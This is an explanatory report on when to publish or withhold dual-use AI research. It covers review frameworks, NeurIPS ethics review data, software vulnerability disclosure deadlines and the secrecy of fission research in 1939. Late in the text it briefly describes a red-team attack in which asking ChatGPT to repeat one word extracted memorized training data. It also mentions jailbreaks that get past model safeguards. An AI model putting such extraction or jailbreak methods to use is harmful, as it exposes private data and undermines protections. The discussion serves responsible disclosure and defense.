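| Who will work on a defense? | Hardly anyone | Many people who would not otherwise have done so |
| Does a good defense exist? | The weakness is fundamental | A small change removes it |
| How does the defense spread? | Millions of people must change their habits | One company can change its own system |

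Researchers often defend a risky paper by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision. If every group relied on it, all of them would publish, even if they all preferred that nobody did. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

They also recommend judging a line of research as a whole, because a harmless paper may need only one improvement to become dangerous. When OpenAI held back part of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, critics objected that the model wouldn't be useful for propaganda because its text was too hard to control, but other researchers were soon building models that were easier to control.

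### Why software norms may not suit AI

Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that publishing flaws often helps defenders. The maker can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, since software has so many.

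Computer security researchers normally publish the flaws they find, but this practice drew criticism when applied to locks, which are difficult to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had found a flaw in the Clipper chip nine years earlier, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Owners all over the world would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the method.

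Many misuses of AI resemble the lock problem because they exploit human habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who telephoned a company and used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice. They exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but a telephone company would have to monitor private calls to use it, and it would sometimes flag real voices as fake. Attackers can also adapt. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that after their detector removed the articles it recognized, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained it on many of them.

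AI researchers have borrowed arguments from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, who reproduced GPT-2 as a master's student, criticized OpenAI for delaying the model's release by several months, pointing out that software researchers often wait only about one. But the shorter delay makes sense for software because a fix is usually ready by then. Similarly, under NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*, a paper that presents a new attack on AI systems is expected to include defenses, "as is standard in computer security". That rule makes sense for an attack on a program, but researchers who publish a voice-cloning paper may have no defense to offer.

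Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of AI cases, publication would aid misuse more than protection. They reason from examples, not measurements, and the examples come from a time when the main worries were fake text and fake voices. AI that finds software flaws has since become a leading concern, and companies can patch those flaws. The norms of computer security suit that research better than they suit voice cloning, so a panel should ask what kind of system the misuse would exploit before it adopts any field's rules.

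### When withholding pays: an illustration with invented figures

A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. Suppose the university team tells the banks about its voice program at once but keeps it from everyone else. The team can stop withholding it when the banks' defenses are ready. If another team publishes the same method first, withholding it further is pointless. The useful length of the delay, *T*, is therefore

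*T* = min(*R*, *D*)

where *R* is the number of months until someone else publishes and *D* is the number of months the banks need. Withholding pays if

*h* · *T* > *c* · *T* + *F*

Here *h* is the harm that fraudsters would do each month with the published program until the defenses were ready. *c* is the value of the defensive and scientific work that outsiders could have done with the program in each month it was kept secret. *F* is the one-time cost of the review.

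The following figures are invented. Fraudsters would steal $5 million a month, and the banks need six months to change their telephone checks. Each month of secrecy costs $1 million in lost defensive work, because outside researchers cannot study the program, and $2 million in lost scientific work. The review costs $1 million.

| Another team publishes after | Useful delay | Harm avoided | Work lost plus review | Net gain |
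|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5 months | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $0 |
| 4 months | 4 months | $20 million | $13 million | $7 million |
| 12 months | 6 months | $30 million | $19 million | $11 million |

If another team is about to publish, the delay is too short to justify the review. If nobody else will publish for a year, the team should still publish after six months, because the banks will be safe by then and further secrecy would only delay research.

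The result depends on telling the banks. Suppose the team tells no one and another team publishes after four months. The banks learn of the danger only then, and fraudsters steal $30 million during the six months the banks need to respond, the same amount they would have stolen if the first team had published on the first day. The secrecy has only postponed the theft, and the science has suffered in the meantime. Complete secrecy makes more sense where no defense is possible, because defenders could do little with a warning.

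The calculation also supports Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to think about the whole field. If the four-month figure is based on a rival university that would also agree to wait, and nobody else would make the discovery within a year, the net gain rises from $7 million to $11 million. It doesn't rise if the next discoverer is a criminal or a laboratory that publishes everything.

The calculation's weak point is *h*, the monthly harm, because nobody can measure it before publication. With a four-month delay, withholding is worthwhile only if *h* exceeds $3.25 million. If a panel estimated *h* at $5 million and the true figure was $2 million, it would expect a gain of $7 million from withholding but get a loss of $5 million. Harm would also change over time, since fraudsters need time to learn a new method. A panel could still use the calculation to find out which guess matters most and then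 ask an expert about it.

### Ethics review at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has the longest-running experiment with reviewing AI papers for possible harm. In 2020 the conference first required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, good and bad. It warned in its call for papers that it might reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of scientific quality, for instance if the paper's primary purpose was harm or injury.

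Reviewers could flag papers for ethical review, and a pool of 22 ethics reviewers examined the 13 flagged papers that had strong scientific reviews. The organizers rejected four for ethical reasons and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing the risks more clearly. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) quotes these figures from the organizers. Its author, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, could not tell what criteria they had used for the rejections. He accepted that there might be good reasons, but saw a fine line between enforcing professional ethics and rejecting papers because one dislikes their questions or results.

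NeurIPS then shifted its ethics review from screening papers to advising authors. In 2021 reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and ethics reviewers considered flagged papers whether or not NeurIPS was likely to accept them. The organizers rejected one paper on ethical grounds in the main program and accepted eight with conditions, all of which the authors met. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) explains that the organizers wanted to prompt reflection, not to police submissions. Ethics reviewers usually asked authors to add a discussion of the problem, but sometimes recommended limits on distributing code or data.

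The process has since grown, and a Code of Ethics has governed it since 2023. That year, reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.77 percent of submissions, and 396 people served as ethics reviewers, according to NeurIPS (2023). Under the 2026 rules, the program committee still decides which papers to accept, and ethics reviewers advise it on risks and remedies. NeurIPS does not publicly identify flagged papers, and researchers whose papers are accepted can choose whether to publish their ethics reviews.

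Misuse is only a small part of this work. Of the 395 papers flagged in the main program in 2023, 122 raised concerns about discrimination or fairness. Privacy and security together accounted for 91, and many privacy cases concern people who never agreed to the use of their data. Under the NeurIPS code, authors should consider whether others could use their work to injure, defraud or impersonate people. They should release high-risk models with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept, and follow the owner's disclosure procedure when they expose a flaw in a system. But they must also provide enough information for others to reproduce the results. Anyone submitting a risky paper must satisfy both demands, and the code does not specify which takes priority.

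The schedule is a bigger obstacle to using this process for security. The main ethics review in 2026 ran from July 6 to July 20, weeks after authors had submitted their papers. Many AI researchers post their papers online by the time they submit them, so reviewers can't delay the release. A conference can deny dangerous work the prestige of acceptance, which gives authors a reason to be careful, but only the authors and their employers can keep the work private.

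### Other conferences and the Partnership's advice

ICML, another leading AI conference, also required an impact statement in 2025. Authors who saw nothing worth highlighting could use a standard sentence saying so. This saves time on harmless papers but makes it easy for authors to skip considering their paper's impact.

In 2025, USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, required authors to discuss the harm that publication might cause as well as any harm from the research itself. Reviewers could reject a paper that did this badly. Authors who found flaws in real systems had to explain how they were dealing with them, for example by telling the systems' makers. The conference also expected authors to share their code and data by default and to justify any exception, which suits a field where most flaws can be fixed.

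The Partnership on AI made six recommendations in 2021. Individual researchers should include more information about risks in their papers and make it normal to discuss those risks with colleagues. Research leaders should review projects earlier and praise people who point out dangers. Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences of their work, and should set up a separate review for papers that may be too risky to publish in full.

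The additional information would include how much computing power the project used. This figure helps other scientists repeat the work and shows a reviewer how much a misuser would have to spend to do the same. For small advances on familiar methods, Partnership on AI would accept a short statement that cites an earlier discussion of the risks. For major advances, it wants longer discussions, in proportion to what the paper contributes.

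The Partnership also lists ways its advice could backfire. A published discussion of possible misuse might give criminals ideas, so a journal may need to remove parts of it. Authors might play down the importance of their work to avoid a longer review. Reviewers who believe they have found every danger may be less alert afterward than if they had never looked. These risks are a good reason to keep reviews short and revisit decisions, but they don't justify skipping review.

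NeurIPS has adopted something close to the last two recommendations, though without a panel that specializes in security. The Partnership could not require anyone to follow the other recommendations.

### What researchers thought in 2019

A survey from before these experiments suggests that many AI researchers would accept some form of review. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML whether research institutions should practice pre-publication review (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Seventeen percent of those invited, or 524 people, answered at least part of the survey.

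| Should institutions practice pre-publication review? | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 20% |
| Somewhat agree | 39% |
| Somewhat disagree | 19% |
| Strongly disagree | 14% |
| Don't know | 6% |

The 59 percent who agreed were endorsing a fairly mild form of review. Zhang and colleagues defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing work that might do harm. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour and be able to affect decisions, such as whether to leave out part of the research. The definition did not mention outside experts or a panel that could overrule the authors. Support for a stricter system might have been lower.

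Among the same researchers, 84 percent said a general description of the methods must always be public, but only 22 percent said this of the trained model. Most could therefore have accepted a review that withheld the weights but allowed the paper to be published. These answers are seven years old and predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of what the field would have accepted then than of what it would accept today.

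Researchers did not always act on their support in principle. Kaffee and colleagues collected 48 complete survey responses from language researchers between April and June 2022. Of the respondents, 77 percent called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 percent often or always thought about it, and nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse. The sample is small. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to finish the questionnaire, so the true share who took no steps may have been higher.

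### Whether reviewers can foresee misuse

Opponents of review argue that nobody can predict how people will use a general method. Kaffee and colleagues summarize a 2009 critique of forbidding science in which Marchant and Pope made this point about research in general. Marchant and Pope also argued that one country cannot enforce a ban on others and that laws go out of date as a science advances. NeurIPS tells its reviewers that impact often comes from many papers together, which makes it hard to hold any one paper responsible.

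The conference's own records support the objection. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That is more than the roughly 0.6 expected by chance, but each committee still missed most of the papers the other flagged. The specialists also disagreed on about a quarter of the papers that had two ethics reviews, with one reviewer seeing an ethical problem and the other seeing none.

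False alarms were also common. NeurIPS (2022) found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 papers reviewers had flagged in the main program that year. In both years the organizers also had to search for terms such as "facial recognition" to find papers the reviewers had missed.

These figures probably understate what a security panel could do. The reviewers were mostly AI scientists with little guidance on what to flag, and the 2021 form listed plagiarism as an ethical issue. Bengio, Raji and colleagues report that some reviewers flagged papers simply for presenting results badly. A panel that included fraud investigators and considered only misuse would have a clearer task. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also requires less foresight, because a panel can ask who would be able to use a kind of technology without predicting each crime.

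Review is less reliable for basic research, because its misuses are hard to foresee. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A panel could hardly have foreseen AI-written phishing from a paper about translation, and withholding the design would have delayed a great deal of useful work. Review is more reliable for results that are already close to a harmful use, such as a working attack on a system that people depend on. Limiting review to such cases would also keep it affordable.

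### The burden on small teams

Review could also favor large laboratories. A company with thousands of employees can appoint lawyers and security experts to an internal panel, while a small university group has to find volunteers and wait for them. Only 37.5 percent of the researchers in Kaffee's survey felt positive about their institutions' help in preventing misuse. Sharing results with selected people might make matters worse if most of them worked for big companies. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that less openness could give a few wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control over AI.

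Shared panels would remove part of this disadvantage. The Partnership on AI proposes a database of experts any group could consult, and suggests exploring a national advisory body like the one US biologists have. Conferences already provide something similar for free. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If reviewers flagged 3.77 percent of these, as in 2023, about 810 papers would need an ethics review. With two reviews per paper and five papers per reviewer, the conference would need about 325 people, fewer than the 396 who served in 2023. Finding that many experts on fraud, hacking or biology would be harder, but a security panel would also review fewer papers.

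It is harder to make access fair than to make costs fair. A panel that lets only approved researchers see a result has to decide whom to approve, and a famous laboratory will find it easier to look trustworthy. Published criteria, such as sound information security and a relevant project, would help because a small group that met them could complain if the panel turned it away. Famous laboratories would still have an advantage, since good security costs money. This is another reason to set an end date for restrictions.

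### Security as a cover for commercial secrecy

Companies began reviewing their own research for misuse before conferences did. In 2019 Google said that it generally sought to share its research but first reviewed the potential for abuse. It said it considered the scale of benefits and harms, how unusual the technology was, and what could reduce the danger. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote this as one of the most notable public positions of the time, though outsiders could not see how Google applied it.

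In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made publication harder for a different reason. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper that the changes were meant to protect the company's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The rules included a six-month embargo on some papers and required researchers to obtain several approvals, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

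Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the decision ended an era of openness. She doubted that DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily under the new rules. Her company stands to benefit from open research, but AlphaFold is a fair example. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes that more than 2 million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2.

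The DeepMind reports show how easily commercial and security motives could mix. A security review might also require a six-month embargo and a chain of approvals, so an outsider who sees only that a paper is late cannot tell which motive caused the delay. The reports do not show that DeepMind lied about security, because the scientists described the motive as commercial and DeepMind's reply did not deny it.

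Researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News. A security panel might also delay such a paper, to give OpenAI time to fix the weaknesses. But concern about misuse doesn't explain why DeepMind reportedly held back papers showing that its own models performed worse than others.

Whittlestone and Ovadya argue that established procedures and institutions could stop laboratories from using misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. A company could record the specific misuse it fears, the defense it is waiting for and the date it will reconsider. An outside reviewer bound to confidentiality could check that record. A genuine security delay should end when the defense is ready, but a delay for commercial reasons will probably last as long as the result is valuable.

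Such a rule would not force a company to publish. Companies have long kept trade secrets, and a laboratory that wants to protect its lead can give that as its reason for not publishing. The rule would only stop the laboratory from claiming credit for caution, and only if the rule let someone outside the company check.

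## Vulnerability disclosure in computer security

Coordinated disclosure is the practice of telling a software's maker about a flaw privately and publishing the details after a delay. AI researchers cite this precedent more than any other when they argue about what to publish. The computer security field took about two decades to settle on it. In November 2026, Google's and Anthropic's flaw-finding teams both announced that their usual delay had become too long.

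### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a graduate student, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US government responded by funding a center at Carnegie Mellon University, now called CERT/CC, which collects reports of flaws and passes them to software makers. In its early years CERT/CC generally published nothing until a fix was ready, and critics complained that makers could take as long as they liked to fix flaws. One critic, Scott Chasin, started Bugtraq in 1993, a mailing list where people could publish flaws in full even if no fix existed. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already and that embarrassment would make companies act.

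Software makers objected to full disclosure. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called it "information anarchy" and blamed published attack instructions for a series of damaging worms. But Code Red, one of those worms, used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed about a month before the worm appeared, and many victims hadn't installed the fix.

The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2004 that secrecy suits some kinds of defense better than others. As Shevlane and Dafoe summarize his argument, an army should hide the location of its land mines because outsiders have little to teach it. Software flaws, by contrast, are hard to keep secret, and publishing them prompts programmers to improve the code.

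Under the compromise that emerged, a researcher reports a flaw privately and the flaw is published after an embargo, as Babbush and Neven (2026) recount in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a 45-day limit, after which it normally publishes a flaw even if no fix exists. It also acts as a go-between when a researcher cannot reach a maker or when one flaw affects many companies. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how makers should receive reports and announce fixes, but it does not set an embargo length.

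### A Windows flaw and the 90-day rule

Project Zero, a Google team founded in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known disclosure deadline. On October 13, 2014, it told Microsoft about a flaw in Windows 8.1 that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. The deadline was January 11, 2015, but Microsoft planned to release the fix in its monthly update on January 13 and asked Google to wait. Google refused and published the flaw on schedule, along with code that demonstrated it. Microsoft released its fix two days later and complained publicly that Google had put customers at risk over a technicality.

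In February 2015 Project Zero introduced a 14-day grace period for makers that commit to releasing a fix within that time. It kept the 90-day deadline because its researchers had previously let makers choose the publication date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). From February 2015 to July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a fix.

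These figures show that most makers can meet a deadline, though some would have fixed their flaws quickly without one. Project Zero has made rare exceptions. It waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in processors, which are much harder to fix than software.

From 2021, a maker that met the deadline got 30 more days before publication so that users could install the fix. This did not help people whose devices never received it. A chipmaker may fix its driver promptly, for example, while phone manufacturers take months to pass the fix on. In July 2025 Project Zero therefore began announcing the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, so that phone manufacturers would know to expect a fix. Willis (2025), announcing the change for Project Zero, said it would not help attackers because the team would withhold all technical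 details until the deadline.

### Effects on fixes and attacks

The best evidence that disclosure speeds up fixes is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which uses records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors fixed secret and public flaws. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix if the flaw was public. Open-source projects released fixes faster than closed-source companies. The study is observational, so flaws that became public early may have differed from those that stayed secret in ways that also affected how quickly they were fixed.

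Disclosure also affects attacks. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used data from decoy computers that recorded attempts to break in. When a software maker fixed a secret flaw, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined, whereas fixing a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. The jump probably occurred because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker changed. A fix therefore reveals much about the flaw, even if nobody publishes an explanation.

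Together the two studies support reporting a flaw privately to the company before publishing it. The threat of publicity makes companies work faster, and the delay spares users a period when attackers know about an unfixed flaw. However, the data are more than 20 years old, from a time when turning a flaw into a working attack took more skill and time.

### How often others find the same flaw

An embargo protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Two studies published in 2017 gave very different estimates of how often someone else does.

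In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that a private group had held between 2002 and 2016. After a year, outsiders had found and published about 5.7 percent of the flaws. The average flaw stayed secret for almost seven years. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They found that 15 to 20 percent had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the rate reached 20 percent within 90 days.

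If a team keeps 1,000 flaws secret until a 90-day deadline, others would find about 14 of them in that time at RAND's rate, assuming that rate is constant through the year, and 200 at the Android rate.

Much of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from which flaws the researchers studied. The flaws in RAND's study came from specialists who had reason to look for ones that others would miss, and Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in popular programs that many people were searching at once, often for a reward. Their estimate is the better guide for such programs, but it also omits rediscoveries by attackers who tell no one.

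AI has probably raised the rate of rediscovery since then, because people who run similar models on the same code are likely to find the same flaws. According to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026), a member of Red Hat's cryptography team described multiple reports of the same issue in April 2026. Anthropic and Project Zero say that rediscovery has become more likely, but neither gave a figure when it changed its deadlines.

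### Flaws found in bulk

Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. They trace the surge to April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organizations. Reports on the code-hosting site GitHub had already quadrupled in the first three months of the year compared with the previous 90 days, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe an early project in which an older Claude model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

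Anthropic (2026) publishes the most detailed figures on what happens to such findings. Its models search open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
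| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, up from 6 percent (97 of 1,596) in late May. Over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a known fix grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Many of the reports are recent, and maintainers will fix more of them in time. Still, Anthropic has reported more than twice as many flaws in a year as Project Zero did in its first 11 years.

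The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. The firms' 94 percent confirmation rate therefore doesn't apply to most of what maintainers received. That rate also counts duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings where both were available. Claude rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities, but he took the figures from Anthropic's records.

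Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in February 2026 because so many described flaws that AI had invented. The reports have since become much better, but his workload has not fallen. A good report takes hours or days to assess, though fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Stenberg notes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that reports rarely include a fix. Many also describe ordinary bugs or repeat earlier reports.

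Rushed fixes can also cause damage. Hendrix and Faler report that outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration within a week in November, which suggested that hurried patching was breaking systems.

Anthropic has also published 7,349 hashes of its findings so that it can later prove what it knew and when. But Garrity notes that by September Anthropic had updated the list only twice, in bulk. A hash only proves that a finding existed by the day the hash appeared online, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic for any earlier date.

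### Shorter deadlines

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero dropped both the grace period and the extra 30 days for users to install a fix. It now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not the maker has fixed them, with a few exceptions such as flaws attackers are already using. Silvanovich (2026) says in *Policy and Disclosure* that the delay will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The examples below show the effect on two flaws.

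| Rule in force | Publication if the maker fixes the flaw on day 47 | Publication if the maker fixes it on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to November 2026 | Day 77 | Day 120 at the latest, if the maker qualified for the grace period |
| From November 13, 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| From February 2, 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| From January 3, 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

Under the 2028 rule, a maker that takes 47 days would leave its users exposed to a public, unfixed flaw for 17 days. Silvanovich argues that users are already exposed, because AI helps attackers find flaws during the embargo. AI also lets attackers work out a flaw from its fix almost at once, so she sees no point in keeping a flaw secret once a fix is out. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports similar concerns from the security researcher Himanshu Anand.

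Three days later, Anthropic said it would cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports sent in January 2027. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives much the same reasons. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, and it gives makers longer to fix less serious flaws. Silvanovich rejects deadlines based on severity because a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but severity does affect how much harm they can do, and a maintainer with 50 reports has to choose which flaws to fix first.

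Software makers warned Project Zero that suddenly shortening the disclosure delay would leave users exposed while companies were still improving their processes. They also said that strict deadlines could push them to fix flaws Project Zero had reported before more serious ones, and that companies which could not meet a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening the delay in stages.

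These concerns are strongest for volunteer projects. A deadline worked on Microsoft because Microsoft had engineers it could move to the problem, but a volunteer project may have no engineers to spare. Anthropic already has reports of serious bugs that are past its 90-day limit, and it has given the maintainers 30 more days before it publishes them. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic includes a suggested fix where it can, agrees on a pace before sending many reports to one project, and may grant an extra 14 days to a maintainer who is making progress. This help will probably benefit small projects more than the shorter deadline will.

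Others want to change who manages the process. Melissa Hathaway calls for governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate disclosure and large-scale patching, in an article that Schneier (2026) summarizes in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI lets maintainers decide who learns of them first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). Writing for Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that speed cannot replace a process run by people who trust one another.

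A hint may also be enough to defeat an embargo. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw well before the public fix, once he knew roughly what it was about. Project Zero's 2025 practice of naming affected products early now looks riskier than it did at the time. The name of a large product is still a weak clue, but attackers can learn from it where a skilled team has recently found a flaw.

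### What makes disclosure work, and whether AI fits

Coordinated disclosure works only if somebody can fix the flaw, the fix reaches users quickly, and a deadline keeps the maker from delaying forever. These conditions hold only partly for AI.

| What a researcher has found | Who can fix it | How the fix spreads | What a deadline can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in ordinary software | Its maker | Through updates, often automatic | Press the maker to act |
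| A flaw in a closed AI model | Its developer, often only partly | To every user at once | Press the developer to act |
| A new AI capability | Often nobody in particular | Through changes in habits and institutions | Set a date for publication |
| A flaw in an open-weight model | Its developer, in a new version | Only to people who switch versions | Press for a new version, but old copies stay exposed |

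Computer security's disclosure practices fit closed AI models best. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output text memorized from its training data, including personal details. For about $200 they extracted more than 10,000 passages. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on November 28, 90 days later.

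OpenAI could block the request for every user without anyone installing an update. But the researchers distinguished this trick from the underlying vulnerability, which is that language models memorize some of their training data. Blocking one phrase does not remove the memorized text, and other phrases may retrieve it. A software maker can often delete the faulty line of code, whereas an AI developer may have to retrain the model and still not know whether the problem is gone.

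The same difficulty applies to jailbreaks, requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, says that nobody currently knows how to stop attackers from making models misbehave. Developers can still make attacks harder, so private reports are worthwhile. It is less clear how long to delay publication, because the developer may have only a partial fix when the delay ends. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, asks how long the delay should be for a jailbreak that affects every customer of a model, and who should assess it.

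Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies, so reporting them to one developer is not enough. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report form, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a center that would pass reports to every affected developer. The center would do for AI what CERT/CC does for software, and it would be the easiest part of the software disclosure system to copy.

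Research on new capabilities usually lacks the first condition because, as with voice cloning, no single company can supply a fix. In 2019, Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, nevertheless relied on the comparison with computer security. He had first criticized OpenAI for delaying GPT-2, saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a language model, he accepted that there were dangers but argued, according to Shevlane and Dafoe, that openness would help researchers guard against them. Supporting this argument requires evidence that a defense exists and that the people who need it can adopt it.

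Published weights do not meet the second condition, because nobody can recall the old copies. Users of a faulty browser want the fix, but if a researcher finds a phrase that defeats a model's safeguards, misusers have good reason to keep the old version. Publishing the phrase may still help companies that run the model to block it on their own services. It also helps misusers, though mainly those who cannot already remove the safeguards.

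## Dual-use research in biology and nuclear physics

Nuclear physicists and biologists have tried hard to hold back dangerous results, but they could seldom rely on waiting 90 days for a fix, because no company can issue a patch for an atomic bomb or a new virus. American physicists kept their main findings on nuclear fission secret from 1940 until after the Second World War. Biologists have nearly always published in the end, and US policy has moved from judging their papers to deciding which experiments the government will fund.

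### Szilard and the fission papers

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more neutrons, these could split other nuclei in a chain reaction and release enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that in 1935 Szilard proposed sharing dangerous results only among physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found the idea alien to science.

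Szilard tried again in New York in early 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction unlikely. Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, promising to send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

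The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to have the journal delay publishing them. On March 31 Szilard's group cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a Washington group also studying fission promised to cooperate.

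Joliot refused because he believed in open science and his team needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted by two refugees, or that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. They had also read a news release that wrongly suggested a Washington team had already published the French team's discovery. Columbia then released its papers, which had been held back for a few weeks. On April 22 the French published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons, and Weart credits this paper with prompting official research programs in Britain and Germany.

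The attempt to keep fission research unpublished had taken little effort, but a single refusal ended it. When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States carried on. As late as April 1940, a US government committee's only response to Szilard was to suggest that physicists censor themselves.

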